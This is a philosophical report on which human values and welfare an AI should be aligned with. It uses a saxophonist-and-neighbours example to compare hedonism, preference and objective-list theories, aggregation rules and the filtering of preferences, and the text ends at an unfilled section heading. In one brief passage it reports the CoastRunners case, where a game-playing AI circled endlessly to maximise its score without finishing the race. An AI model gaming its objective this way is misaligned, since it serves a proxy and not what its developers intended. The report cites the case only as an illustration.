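# Individual preferences, pleasure and total welfare in the design of value-aligned AI

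## The question and a worked case

Value alignment is the task of making AI systems act in accordance with human values. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divides it into the technical question of how to encode values so that a system reliably acts on them and the normative question of which values to encode. One normative problem arises as soon as a system acts for more than one person. Giving one person what they want or enjoy often leaves others worse off, so designers need a rule for deciding when a gain to one person justifies a loss to the rest, or the reverse.

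Developers already face this question when they train chat models on people's comparisons of pairs of answers, because they pool comparisons from many people who disagree. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that this makes alignment a problem of social choice (choosing one outcome for a group whose members want different things), and that the standard training method largely sidesteps this problem.

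The usual one-line statements of the goal, that an AI should follow human intentions or be "helpful, honest and harmless", do not supply a rule. *A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel, 2025) argued that both are incomplete because they give too little guidance to a system that works across many domains with several parties. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) holds that AI assistants must respond appropriately to the competing claims of users, developers and society. That seems right, but it leaves open what counts as an appropriate response, which is the hard part.

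### A saxophonist and a thousand neighbours

Suppose a town has an AI schedule the use of its public square. A saxophonist asks to play there every evening, and the AI can either allow or forbid it. A thousand neighbours live within earshot. Suppose also that the AI has a number for each person's welfare, meaning how well life goes for that person, and that all the numbers are on the same scale.

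| | Welfare if the AI forbids it | Welfare if the AI allows it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The saxophonist | 20 | 70 | +50 |
| Each of 1,000 neighbours | 60 | 59.94 | −0.06 |
| All the neighbours together | 60,000 | 59,940 | −60 |
| Everyone | 60,020 | 60,010 | −10 |

The simplest rule adds up the gains and losses and picks the option with the higher total. The saxophonist gains 50 and the 1,000 neighbours lose 0.06 each, or 60 in total, so playing produces a net loss of 10. An AI that follows this rule therefore forbids the playing.

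The result depends on the number of neighbours. The same AI allows the music with 833 neighbours, whose losses total 49.98, but not with 834, whose losses total 50.04, even though each neighbour loses the same amount in both cases. If gains and losses shrink in proportion to the number of evenings, a compromise of playing on half of them is still worse than silence, because the total is 25 − 30 = −5.

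Given the same figures, an AI following other rules would allow the playing. The rules lead to different decisions here because one person has a great deal at stake and starts out badly off, while each of the others has almost nothing at stake and starts out well off.

Real disputes rarely isolate the question of whether many barely noticeable losses can add up to something serious, as the invented case does. In 2025 a judge compared the buskers of Leicester Square in London to psychological torture. BBC News' *Buskers are 'psychological torture' says judge* reports that the media company Global Radio said the noise had driven some of its staff to work in cupboards, and that the judge spoke of "industrially amplified daily concerts". The court ordered Westminster City Council to stop the nuisance, and the council suspended two busking pitches, according to Local Government Lawyer. People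 working in cupboards have lost much more than 0.06, so a judge can side with them without deciding whether tiny losses add up to a serious one.

The invented figures also assume that someone can find out what the music is worth to the saxophonist, and that someone can make an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person gains or loses more than another. Without that comparison, the 50 and the 0.06 can't be added together. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions.

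### Three questions that are easy to run together

People who disagree about the square may differ on what is good for each person, on how to combine what is good for different people, or on who has the right to decide. They can agree on one of these and still disagree on the other two.

Philosophers use "welfare" and "well-being" for what is ultimately good for someone, as opposed to useful for getting something else. The words "good for" distinguish welfare from other kinds of value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry gives the example of a Vermeer, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but isn't good for the painting. Similarly, a gift to charity may be morally good without being good for the giver. So the beauty of the saxophone music doesn't count as welfare, and it affects the sum only through what it does for the people who play or hear it. Welfare can also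 fall below zero, when a life is worse for the person than no life at all, though nobody in the square is near that point.

The words "pleasure" and "preference" are often used in place of "welfare". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005) uses the word broadly, to cover every kind of feeling good, including joy, gladness, liking and enjoyment. Its *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "this person prefers X to Y". A person can prefer the less pleasant of two options. For example, a saxophonist might have a more pleasant evening at home but still prefer to go out and play badly in the cold, because getting better at the instrument matters more to them.

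A preference also doesn't show how much is at stake for the person who holds it. A neighbour who would lie awake and a neighbour who would hardly notice may both prefer silence to the saxophone, and a record of that preference would be the same for both. Economists accepted this limit deliberately. They had assumed that people prefer whatever gives them more pleasure, until Vilfredo Pareto argued in the early twentieth century that nobody could measure pleasure accurately and that social scientists should make do with the order in which people rank their options. Hedonism holds that welfare consists in pleasant experience, preference theory that it consists in satisfied preferences, and objective-list theory that it consists in a list of goods such as knowledge and friendship.

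The next question is how the goods of different people combine. An individual claim is a person's reason for choosing one outcome over another, based on what is at stake for that person. Voorhoeve's *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* gives an account of claims for a public health budget, and Tomlin's *On Limited Aggregation* (2017) restates it for well-being in general. A person has a claim if and only if their welfare is at stake, so someone in another city who hates saxophones has no claim on the timetable. Claims compete when no outcome satisfies them all. A claim is stronger the more the person stands to gain and the worse off they would be without the gain.

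The saxophonist's claim is stronger than any single neighbour's on both counts. The saxophonist would gain 50 from a level of 20, while a neighbour whom the AI spares the music would gain 0.06 from a level of 59.94. People who accept everything in Voorhoeve's account of strength can still disagree about whether the saxophonist's claim outweighs a thousand neighbours' claims combined.

Getting from claims to a decision takes an aggregation rule, which turns many people's welfare or preferences into one ranking or choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* entry formally defines it as a function that assigns a collective decision to every possible combination of individual inputs, which may be votes, preferences, judgements or measures of welfare. The choice of inputs matters as much as how the rule combines them. If the AI counted votes and each person voted for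 their own welfare, the saxophonist would lose by 1,000 to 1, the same verdict as the plain sum. If each neighbour stood to lose only 0.0001, the vote would go the same way, but the sum would favour playing by 50 − 0.1 = 49.9.

Three people voting for one of two options can produce eight patterns of votes. If a voting rule can assign either option or a tie to each pattern, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible rules. Most of them are silly, but ruling those out takes principles, such as that the result should not depend on who cast which vote, and these principles are open to argument.

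The last question is who may decide. Even if everyone accepted the figures in the table, the neighbours could still ask what gave the AI's developer, or the council, the right to choose the plain sum. Gabriel thinks this problem would remain even if the true moral theory were discovered, because people hold reasonable but conflicting beliefs about value and argument alone would not persuade them all. Designing AI on one doctrine would then mean imposing it on those who reject it.

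Appealing to shared human values doesn't help much either, since a thousand and one people might all favour fairness and still want different timetables. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that the overlap between people's preferences shrinks quickly as the number of people grows, until only abstractions such as justice or welfare remain, and these are too coarse to serve as working objectives.

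The proposal that "AI should satisfy human preferences" assumes a view of what is good for people, but it does not specify how to combine different people's preferences, and it leaves the question of authority to whoever collects them. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) finds a related confusion in "helpful, honest and harmless", because helpfulness presumably concerns usefulness, harmlessness concerns moral norms, and honesty falls somewhere between. Training on human feedback then treats every judgement alike, whether it comes from a deep moral commitment or a passing taste. Two neighbours who reject the saxophone would have identical recorded answers, even if one dislikes jazz and the other believes that nobody should have a public square to themselves every night.

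### What an AI could be aligned with

Gabriel's 2020 article distinguishes six things an AI might be designed to follow. It mostly discusses one person and one AI, so the applications to the square below extend its discussion.

| Target | What the AI goes by | In the square |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The literal command | The council types "no more noise complaints", and the AI closes the square. |
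| Expressed intentions | What the person meant | The council wanted a lively square that people can live beside. |
| Revealed preferences | What people's behaviour shows they prefer | The saxophonist turns up every evening; a few neighbours shut their windows. |
| Ideal preferences (also "informed preferences") | What people would want if they were rational and informed | A neighbour who feared a brass band relaxes on learning that it is one saxophone. |
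| Interests | What is best for each person, objectively speaking | Sleep, income, company and self-respect, whether or not anyone asks for them. |
| Values | What the AI morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it | Perhaps that everyone should have a fair share of public space. |

Each target fixes a fault in an earlier one. An AI that follows instructions literally can produce results nobody wanted, as King Midas did when everything he touched turned to gold. In the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, an AI that its developers had trained to maximise the score circled indefinitely, scoring well but never finishing the race. Following people's intentions instead avoids this problem, but people can intend things that are misinformed, irrational or harmful, and an AI working faster than anyone can direct it may have no stated intention to follow.

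Behaviour gives the AI some evidence even then. Gabriel has several objections to relying on it. Many different sets of goals fit the same behaviour, so inferring goals from behaviour is unreliable, and behaviour provides little evidence about situations people seldom meet, such as emergencies. People choose things that harm them. They also have preferences about how other people should live, and some of these preferences are malicious. People who have had little may come to want little, which could well apply to a saxophonist at 20 who has got used to the police moving street musicians on.

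Ideal preferences leave out the mistakes that come from ignorance and bad reasoning. To use them, the AI must correct the preferences it infers from the evidence, by some standard that its designers must supply. On David Hume's view of reason, the corrected preferences could still be cruel or self-destructive, because a fully informed and rational person can have any aim at all.

Gabriel views interests more favorably. An AI that looked after people's real interests would not assist in self-harm, and people agree fairly widely on the core of well-being, including health, security, education and relationships. But something can be in a person's interest even if they aren't entitled to it, as when a thief benefits from stealing. It could also be wrong to sacrifice an innocent scapegoat even if this would prevent violence and serve the interest of the whole society. Gabriel explicitly says that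 an AI needs a way to manage trade-offs between different people's interests and claims, and a decision about whether future people and animals count.

Values can include all the earlier targets. John Stuart Mill's harm principle, for example, lets people act as they wish unless they harm someone else, so it respects what people want while protecting other people's interests. Designers must then decide which values to use and whose moral beliefs should settle the choice. Gabriel's candidates include everyone's aggregate interest with extra weight for the worst-off, human virtues such as compassion and wisdom, and an ethic of mutual recognition and collective bonds. On whose beliefs should decide, Gabriel stops looking for the true moral theory and seeks fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse. That seems a better aim for something as public as a town square,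 though part of the disagreement then becomes one about what counts as fair.

Most of the list, then, is about what to consult in a single person. An AI could know the ideal preferences of the saxophonist and every neighbour perfectly and still not know what to do at six o'clock. It is tempting to decide by the plain sum, partly for a technical reason. Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise a total of numerical rewards, and Gabriel expected in 2020 that it would be easier to fit such systems to moral theories with the same maximising structure than to theories built on individual rights. If so, designers could adopt the sum because it was convenient, without anyone having argued for it.

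The following sections cover the parts of this decision in roughly the order a designer would face them. The first sections cover theories of what is good for a person, which preferences should count, and what to do when people's choices don't match their welfare. The next sections cover the common scale, the rules for adding up, and the protections that might keep one person from losing out to many small gains for others: limits on aggregation, personal rights, lotteries, and principles that everyone could accept. The report then uses these ideas to examine how current training methods combine preferences. Later sections discuss beings that gain far more from resources than humans do, the long-run futures that would be best under each theory, and how people who disagree about welfare might choose between those futures. The report concludes by weighing the arguments and evidence.

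## Three theories of what is good for a person

The saxophonist gains 50 units of welfare by playing in the square, but a designer would still have to say what welfare is. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) sorted the main answers into hedonism, preference theory (which philosophers often call "desire theory") and objective-list theory. In everyday life the three mostly agree, because people tend to want things worth having and to enjoy getting them. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, guessed from personal experience that selfish preferences and pleasure coincide about 90% of the time. The theories disagree more when someone proposes to replace one good with another, which an AI running a town square might well do.

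### Hedonism

Hedonists count only pleasant and unpleasant experience, so money, health and fairness matter to them only through their effects on how people feel. Heathwood (2014) points out in *Subjective theories of well-being* that this doesn't commit hedonists to selfishness or to a life of food and sex. Many have recommended intellectual pleasures, which last longer and have fewer painful after-effects.

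Hedonists disagree about what pleasure is. On the felt-quality view, it is a single kind of sensation, in the same category as an itch. On the attitudinal view, it is the attitude of enjoying or being pleased by something, which may be a sensation or a fact, such as the fact that a concert went well. Fred Feldman, who defends the attitudinal view, imagines a man called Stoicus who has no sensory pleasures but is thoroughly pleased with his quiet life. Stoicus's life contains a great deal of pleasure on the attitudinal view but none on the felt-quality view. The attitudinal view also guarantees that people are never indifferent to their own pleasure, since being pleased by something is a way of caring about it. Its drawback is that it makes hedonism look rather like preference theory.

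An older dispute is about whether pleasures differ only in amount. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, valued a pleasure by such things as its intensity and duration, so he thought a children's game was as good as poetry if it gave as much pleasure. John Stuart Mill replied in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that pleasures also differ in quality. He counted one pleasure as higher than another if people who knew both would choose it even when it brought more discontent, and wouldn't give it up for any amount of the other.

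An AI that followed Mill's view would not trade a musician's music for any number of comfortable evenings on the sofa. But it is unclear whether the view is still hedonism. If the higher pleasure is better because it is more pleasant, Bentham's measure already covers it. If it is better for some other reason, then something besides pleasantness makes lives go well. Mill's defenders can reply that pleasantness itself comes in different kinds, and that no amount of a lower kind can match a higher one. But a designer who agreed could no longer add all pleasures into one total.

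The case for hedonism starts from the nearly undisputed claim that suffering is bad for the one who suffers. Bramble argues in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* that the right motivation for the theory is the "experience requirement", the principle that something can benefit or harm a being only if it affects that being's experience. It is hard to see how an event could harm someone whose life feels exactly the same with it as without it. This principle comes close to hedonism but does not entail it, because features of experience other than pleasantness might matter too.

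For a hedonist, a claim to a particular pleasure is a claim to an amount of good feeling, and anything else that produced the same amount would satisfy it equally well. If playing the saxophone is worth 50, a new hobby or a harmless drug that feels 50 better than the saxophonist's present evenings is worth 50 too. An attitudinal hedonist would add that the pleasure is *in* playing, so pleasure in gardening is a different pleasure, but the two are worth the same if the person enjoys them equally. The order of pleasures does not affect a plain total either. Robert Nozick observed in *The Experience Machine* that most people would prefer a life of rising happiness to one of declining happiness with the same sum, and would give up some happiness to get it.

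### The experience machine and its experiments

Nozick made his best-known objection to hedonism in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that stimulates the brain so that its user believes they are writing a great novel or making a friend while they float in a tank. A later version makes the choice lifelong and lets everyone else plug in too, so that nobody has to stay outside to look after others. If only experience matters, people should accept. Nozick expected most to refuse, because they want to do things, not just feel as if they are doing them.

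Most people's refusal to enter the machine doesn't prove that contact with reality is good for them, any more than the popularity of wealth proves that wealth is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* therefore treats the argument as an inference that the best explanation for the refusal is that contact with reality is good in itself. Other explanations could undermine the argument, and researchers have tested several since about 2010. The most discussed is status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for leaving things as they are.

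In a 2010 paper, Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's offer by asking students to imagine learning that they had been inside a machine all their lives and to choose whether to leave. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tested Nozick's own version and several rewrites on first-year marketing and philosophy students. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, and Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, recruited people online.

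| Study | Who answered | The choice | Favoured real life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers (2013) | 79 students | Nozick's original offer | 84% |
| De Brigard (2010) | 24 students | Leave the machine for a real life nobody describes | 54% |
| De Brigard (2010) | 24 students | Leave it for a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| De Brigard (2010) | 24 students | Leave it for life as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |
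| Weijers (2013) | 77 students | What is best for a stranger who has spent half his life in each, with more pleasure in the machine | 45% |
| Rowland | 81 people online | The same stranger, with equal pleasure in both | 90% |
| Weijers (2018) | 140 people online | A place in a machine for oneself | 58% |
| Weijers (2018) | 101 people online | The same, after all one's family and friends have plugged in | 32% |

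If people simply valued reality above pleasure, their choice wouldn't depend on which life they started in. De Brigard's study suggests that it does, since half of his students would have stayed in the machine rather than leave for a real life in Monaco. His samples were so small, though, that one student's answer changes each percentage by about four points. Rowland adds that reversing the scenario doesn't remove status quo bias, because people may now favour the machine out of attachment to the life they already have.

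Weijers tried to remove status quo bias by asking people to choose for a stranger, Boris, who has switched between the machine and reality without noticing, has spent half his life in each, and has had nearly all his best experiences in the machine. Support for reality was about 40 percentage points lower than in Nozick's original scenario. Weijers's 2018 slides attribute 16 of those points to removing irrelevant worries, 12 to choosing for a stranger rather than oneself, and 12 to giving the stranger no single status quo. Status quo bias therefore accounts for 12 of the roughly 40 points, or perhaps up to 24 if choosing for someone else also weakens it.

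Some of the rest comes from people who don't accept the set-up. Of those who refused Nozick's offer in Weijers's study, 34% gave reasons that the story rules out, such as that the machine might break down. Löhr (2018), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, found evidence against the idea that philosophers' training protects them from this mistake, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that it affected 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the laypeople. When Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill, acceptance rose from 29% to 53%. But a pill that makes people feel wonderful still leaves them among their real friends, so that result is weak evidence of how much they value reality.

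Rowland objects to this whole line of research because someone can think reality is good for Boris and still send him back to the machine, where he would enjoy life so much more. To remove the effect of enjoyment, Rowland made the two lives equally pleasant, and 73 of 81 people chose reality. Seven of the other eight either seemed to have ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant. The survey did not offer "it makes no difference" as an answer, a serious flaw according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Rowland replies that people who thought it made no difference should have split about evenly between the two options, and that only one of the 73 expressed that view when explaining their choice.

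That answers the complaint about the missing box, but anyone with the slightest doubt about hedonism should still choose reality if they lose no pleasure by doing so. Rowland's result therefore suggests that few people are fully convinced hedonists. It doesn't show how much pleasure people would give up for reality.

The last two rows of the table suggest that much of the resistance to the machine comes from attachment to other people. In both versions, each machine holds one person, who meets only simulated friends. When respondents can't be with their real friends either way, most choose the simulations. Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, asks whether this attachment is a bias. Basil Smith, who ran a survey in 2011, thought it was a rational wish to keep things of value. If Smith is right, some of what looks like status quo bias is evidence that people value particular relationships,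 which is awkward for hedonists. However, the 68% who plug in seem content with convincing simulations of their friends.

Hedonists can also accept that people care about reality but deny that this makes reality good for them. Roger Crisp points out that people who chase pleasure directly tend to get less of it, while those who think a game or a book is worthwhile in itself become absorbed and enjoy it more. People would then have good hedonistic reasons to believe, falsely, that things other than pleasure are good in themselves. This explanation is possible, but a hedonist could give it for almost any inconvenient intuition. The experiments leave Nozick's argument much weaker than textbooks used to suggest. They support the modest claim that most people give reality some weight and that many of them would trade it for enough pleasure.

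### Preference theories

In preference theory, a wish is satisfied when it comes true, whether or not the person feels satisfied. Many parents would rather have a living child they believe is dead than a dead child they believe is alive and happy. The second situation would feel far better to them, but on this theory the first is better for them.

The desire theory explains why most people might do badly in the machine, because someone who wants to write a novel, for example, doesn't write one in the tank. The theory is less helpful in the case of people who want to plug in, because it implies that the machine would be good for them. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, likewise questions the usual assumption that Nozick's case troubles only hedonists.

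Preference theory appeals mainly because it leaves each person in charge of their own good. The philosopher Peter Railton wrote that it would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" to suppose that what is good for them might fail to engage them at all. Tomasik argues from the Golden Rule. He would want others to respect his preferences, not always to make him happier, so he thinks the nicest way to treat other people is to respect theirs. Economists have the more practical reason that choices seem to reveal preferences.

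People also want things that do them no good. Heathwood's example is someone who wants to eat a dish without knowing that it will cause a severe allergic reaction. Many philosophers respond by counting only informed preferences, which wouldn't include the wish for that dish. But a fully informed version of someone might want things that bore or disgust the actual person, and the theory was supposed to avoid that. A theorist who says that an ideal chooser would want only worthwhile things has adopted an objective list without saying so.

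Heathwood thinks a theory based on actual preferences can account for the example. Eating the dish satisfies one desire but frustrates many others, such as the desires to be free of pain and to play golf tomorrow. So eating it can be good in itself but bad on the whole.

Parfit's best-known case is a problem for adding up preferences in this way. Someone offers to inject you with an addictive drug. Every morning afterwards, you will wake with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The desire isn't pleasant, and it becomes painful only if it goes unmet for an hour. The injection isn't pleasant either. You will have a free lifetime supply, suffer no ill effects and otherwise live as before. On a theory that sums satisfied desires by strength, the drug makes your life better. If each craving has a strength of 10, 101 satisfied mornings outweigh a single wish of strength 1,000 never to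 become an addict. Almost nobody would welcome the offer. By the same sum, an app that created cravings in order to satisfy them would make its users' lives better.

Parfit's solution is to distinguish local preferences, such as the wish for this morning's dose, from global ones, which concern a stretch of life as a whole or one's entire life. Most people prefer a life without the drug to a life with it, however many cravings the drug would satisfy, so counting only global preferences gives the right result here. It works less well for small pleasures, since few people have a preference about their whole lives that depends on one evening with a saxophone.

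Global preferences can also change. Heathwood imagines someone who has wanted for years to go skydiving on their fortieth birthday but dreads it when the day comes. Most people would say the person should ignore the old wish and stay on the ground. But if they would spend decades regretting that choice, perhaps they should jump. In that case, later wishes about the past seem to count, while earlier wishes about the future don't. No version of the theory resolves this very satisfactorily.

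Preference theories face a further problem because people have wishes about things that barely affect their lives. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting them to recover. The stranger does recover, but Parfit never meets them again or hears of it. An unrestricted preference theory implies that the recovery made Parfit's life go better, which he found implausible. One remedy is to count only self-regarding preferences, but then a football fan gains nothing when the team wins. Another is to count only wishes that the person knows have been fulfilled. The fan then benefits, but the theory moves back towards the experience requirement. Some theorists instead accept that Parfit benefits a little.

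Ordinary people also disagree about this. Arrieta and Bolte (2023), in *Red or Blue Pill?*, designed an experiment in which people choose for another participant, "Alex", whose beliefs about getting what he wants can differ from the facts. Arrieta Zefferino, in *What You Don't Know May Hurt You*, reports that 42% of participants treated Alex's welfare as independent of his beliefs, 22% as depending only on his beliefs, and 29% as depending on both. Of these three groups, only the second is close to the experience requirement, since the other two, 71% of participants, give the facts at least some role.

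On a preference theory, a claim to a particular pleasure is usually a wish for that specific thing. Offering the saxophonist a spa weekend that feels just as good leaves the wish to play unfulfilled. The AI could compensate for this loss by satisfying another wish of equal strength, but the saxophonist still wouldn't get what they asked for. A bath might be an adequate substitute if the saxophonist plays only to relax, but not if they want to play for its own sake.

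Because preferences needn't involve feelings, preference theory may also cover beings that hedonism leaves out. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *AI Wellbeing* that language agents, which add memory and planning to a language model, already have desires according to most leading theories of desire. They also argue that these agents could have welfare without being conscious.

### Objective lists and hybrids

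Objective-list theorists hold that some things are good for a person whether or not they want or enjoy them. Their lists usually include pleasure as well as knowledge, friendship, achievement, health, freedom and the appreciation of beauty.

The best argument for such a list is that some lives seem poor even though they go well according to the other theories. John Rawls imagined a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in parks. Thomas Nagel imagined an intelligent adult whose brain injury leaves him like a contented infant, with carers who satisfy all his remaining desires. He is happy and has what he wants, yet most people think that something terrible has happened to him. A list that includes understanding and adult relationships supports that judgment, because he has lost both. Some preference theorists, including Rawls, accept that the grass-counter may have a good life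 but add that it needn't be admirable.

Someone has to decide what goes on the list, and philosophers usually do this by testing candidates against judgements about cases like these. The method works tolerably well until the judgements conflict. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI systems to actively support human flourishing, and they draw on research that measures health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships. They also warn that such a system could push everyone towards a few hidden values while presenting this as kindness, so they would let users and communities choose the goals. That safeguard is sensible, but it leaves much of the decision to people's preferences. A developer who wanted the AI to help the grass-counter would have to overrule him at some point, or at least try to interest him in something else.

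A list doesn't by itself justify force, since freedom and happiness can both be on it and coercion damages both. Critics also call lists arbitrary because nothing explains why these items belong together. Defenders of lists answer that a list with only pleasure on it needs a justification just as much. Weighing the items is a harder problem. Heathwood notes that theories with several basic goods must explain how to compare goods of very different kinds. An AI comparing an hour of friendship with an hour of learning Greek would need numbers that no list provides.

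The more serious objection is that a person may not care about a good on the list. Heathwood describes Henry, who reads that knowledge is one of the basic goods and so works through a textbook on insects. He learns a vast amount, feels no enthusiasm for any of it and never finds a use for it. It is hard to believe that this did Henry any good. An objectivist can remove knowledge from the list, but critics can construct a similar case for freedom, achievement or anything else that doesn't itself consist in caring about something. Many readers will find it hard to accept the objectivist's other possible reply, that Henry benefited slightly without noticing and that his indifference means only that he missed the pleasure that usually comes with knowledge.

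Hybrid theories are meant to keep what is right in both views. In the version Shelly Kagan has explored, well-being consists in enjoying things worth enjoying. Henry gains nothing because he doesn't enjoy his knowledge, and the grass-counter gains little because what he enjoys isn't worth much. A hermit who doesn't want friends isn't missing out on friendship, but would gain if he came to like people. Simple pleasures and pains are a problem for this view. A warm bath seems good for a tired person even if warmth has no special worth, and a headache is bad for them even if it involves no objective evil. A hybrid theorist can count plain pleasure as good by itself, but the theory then has two basic goods instead of one.

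An objective-list theorist treats a claim to a particular pleasure as a claim to whatever listed good it gives access to. A substitute is acceptable if it provides the same good. A musician who can no longer perform at one venue can achieve as much at another, but massages can't compensate for having no chance to achieve anything, however many the musician gets.

### Expensive tastes

Some people can enjoy themselves only by spending a lot of money. Suppose that a unit of enjoyment costs a beer drinker £5 and a wine drinker £50, that these prices never change, and that the two have £100 between them. Maximising total enjoyment means spending everything on beer, which produces 20 units. Equalising enjoyment means giving the wine drinker about £91 and the beer drinker about £9, so that each gets about 1.8 units. If each gets £50, the beer drinker has 10 units and the wine drinker has one.

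Ronald Dworkin used expensive tastes to argue against equality of welfare in the first part of *What Is Equality?* (1981). He imagined Louis, who deliberately cultivates an expensive taste in a society that keeps everyone equally well off. Louis becomes less satisfied with his old share, so the society must give him more and everyone else less. Dworkin thought this plainly unfair. He proposed giving people equal shares of resources instead, measuring each share by what others give up for it. People would then have to satisfy their tastes from their own shares.

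In *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare* (1989), Richard Arneson replied that the example shows only that Louis had a choice. If people have equal opportunities for welfare, someone who passes up cheap tastes for expensive ones has no complaint, but someone who never had the chance to develop cheap tastes may have one. G. A. Cohen, in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (1989), likewise distinguished choice from bad luck. In his example, Fred loves fishing and can easily afford it, while Paul loves photography and can't afford it. Paul didn't choose his expensive taste and may not enjoy fishing.

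Dworkin objected that people who identify with their tastes can't sensibly call them bad luck, since they would refuse a pill that removed them. Cohen replied that their bad luck is that the tastes are expensive. Paul can be glad to love photography and still regret that cameras cost so much. Cohen's reply seems right, but applying it requires finding out which tastes people could have avoided, and an AI that tried to do this would need to pry into many people's childhoods.

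On Voorhoeve and Tomlin's account of claims, an expensive taste doesn't in itself make a person's claim stronger. The losses to everyone who pays for it count against the claim. A person who enjoys only costly things may still have a strong claim, because they would be miserable without those things.

The theories of welfare matter here mostly because they permit different substitutes. A hedonist would ask whether the wine drinker could learn to like beer. A preference theorist must accept the wish for wine as it stands, unless better information would change it. An objective-list theorist can say that wine provides nothing important that beer doesn't. T. M. Scanlon argued similarly in *Preference and Urgency* (1975) that a man's willingness to go hungry to build a monument to his god doesn't give him as strong a claim to help with the monument as he has to help with food.

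### What counts in the square

The saxophonist has an expensive taste too, and the neighbours lose 60 because of it. Suppose the council now offers a soundproof room three streets away, where the saxophonist could play and the neighbours would lose nothing.

| Theory | What the saxophonist's 50 consists of | What a neighbour's 0.06 consists of | Whether the room will do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Enjoyment of the evenings | Irritation and lost relaxation | Yes, to the extent that playing there feels as good |
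| Preference theory | Getting to do what they want, as strongly as they want it | A weak wish for quiet going unmet | Only if they want to play rather than to play in the square |
| Objective-list theory | Achievement, creative work, company | A little less rest or peace at home | For the achievement, perhaps, but not for the company |

These differences can change the decision even for an AI that adds up everyone's gains and losses. With only 700 neighbours, whose losses total 42, playing in the square comes out 8 ahead of silence. If the saxophonist would enjoy the room enough to gain 30, a hedonist AI sends them there. But if they want to play outdoors to passers-by, the room might satisfy so little of that wish that it is worth only 5, and an AI that goes by preferences leaves the saxophonist in the square.

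The theories also differ on which neighbours lose anything. Under hedonism, a neighbour who is away for the summer loses nothing, because they don't hear the music. If that neighbour strongly wants the square to stay quiet in their absence, the loss counts in full under an unrestricted preference theory, but probably doesn't count under a theory limited to self-regarding preferences. Under a crude objective list that includes exposure to good music, a neighbour who dislikes jazz might gain from hearing it, which would be Henry's problem again.

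## Which preferences should count

Before an AI adds an absent neighbour's wish for quiet to other people's preferences, its designers have to decide whether to count it. Counting only informed preferences doesn't settle which preferences should count, because well-informed people can still want others to suffer. They can also want very little because they have never had much, or want something because an AI has led them to want it.

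### One word for three things

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three things that people call preferences. Welfare preferences concern only how outcomes affect the person's own welfare. All-things-considered preferences are about what is best overall, taking other people and morality into account. Elicited preferences are whatever answers a training procedure collects. For example, a council might survey residents about a saxophonist who plays in a public square. One neighbour might prefer silence for her own sake, but think on balance that the saxophonist should play because the square is for everyone. She might then tick "less music" because the form doesn't make clear which of these preferences the council wants to know.

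Suppose developers ask users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, and most say yes. Adding up the answers is a fair way to estimate how much users would enjoy it, but whether the developers should build it also depends on the copyright holders. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore treat elicited preferences as evidence about what matters rather than as the thing to maximise.

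Mixing the first two kinds distorts the sum in a different way. Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, imagines two people, here called Ann and Ben. Ann cares only about her own welfare, while Ben cares about his own and half as much about Ann's, so the strength of his preference equals his welfare plus half of hers.

| | Ann's welfare | Ben's welfare | Total welfare | Ann's preference | Ben's preference | Total preference |
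|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option X | 2 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 7 + 1 = 8 | 10 |
| Option Y | 6 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 11 |

An AI that adds up welfare picks X. An AI that adds up all-things-considered preferences picks Y, because Ben's concern for Ann makes her welfare count one and a half times, while his counts once. Ben ends up worse off because he cares about Ann, even though he prefers X by 8 to 5.

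The same thing can happen in the square. If the saxophonist has a friend abroad who cares half as much about the saxophonist's welfare as about their own, the friend's preference adds 25 in favor of playing, which raises the total from −10 to +15. The AI then allows the music, even though the friend never hears it. Counting such preferences would give people with many friends more weight than lonely people.

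Ng would leave out only concern for others that has no effect on the concerned person's own welfare, so he would still count grief. Suppose that one of two otherwise similar people must die, and only one has relatives who would grieve. Most people would hope that the one with relatives survives, and counting the grief isn't double counting, because the relatives themselves suffer. To show that people also have concern of the kind he leaves out, Ng imagines a choice between a blissful life for you with hell for everyone else, and a slightly less blissful life for you with a pleasant one for everyone else. You will forget the choice at once, so guilt can't spoil the first option, but most people would still choose the second.

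A critic could say that this filter disrespects generous people. Under it, a mother who would rather see her son enjoy a concert than go herself gets a ticket she didn't want. She can give him the ticket, but she couldn't give him some other things an AI might allocate, such as a quiet night. When everyone affected would be happier with the generous arrangement, an AI has little reason to refuse it. The filter matters more when the generosity would leave a third person worse off.

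### Malice, envy and meddling

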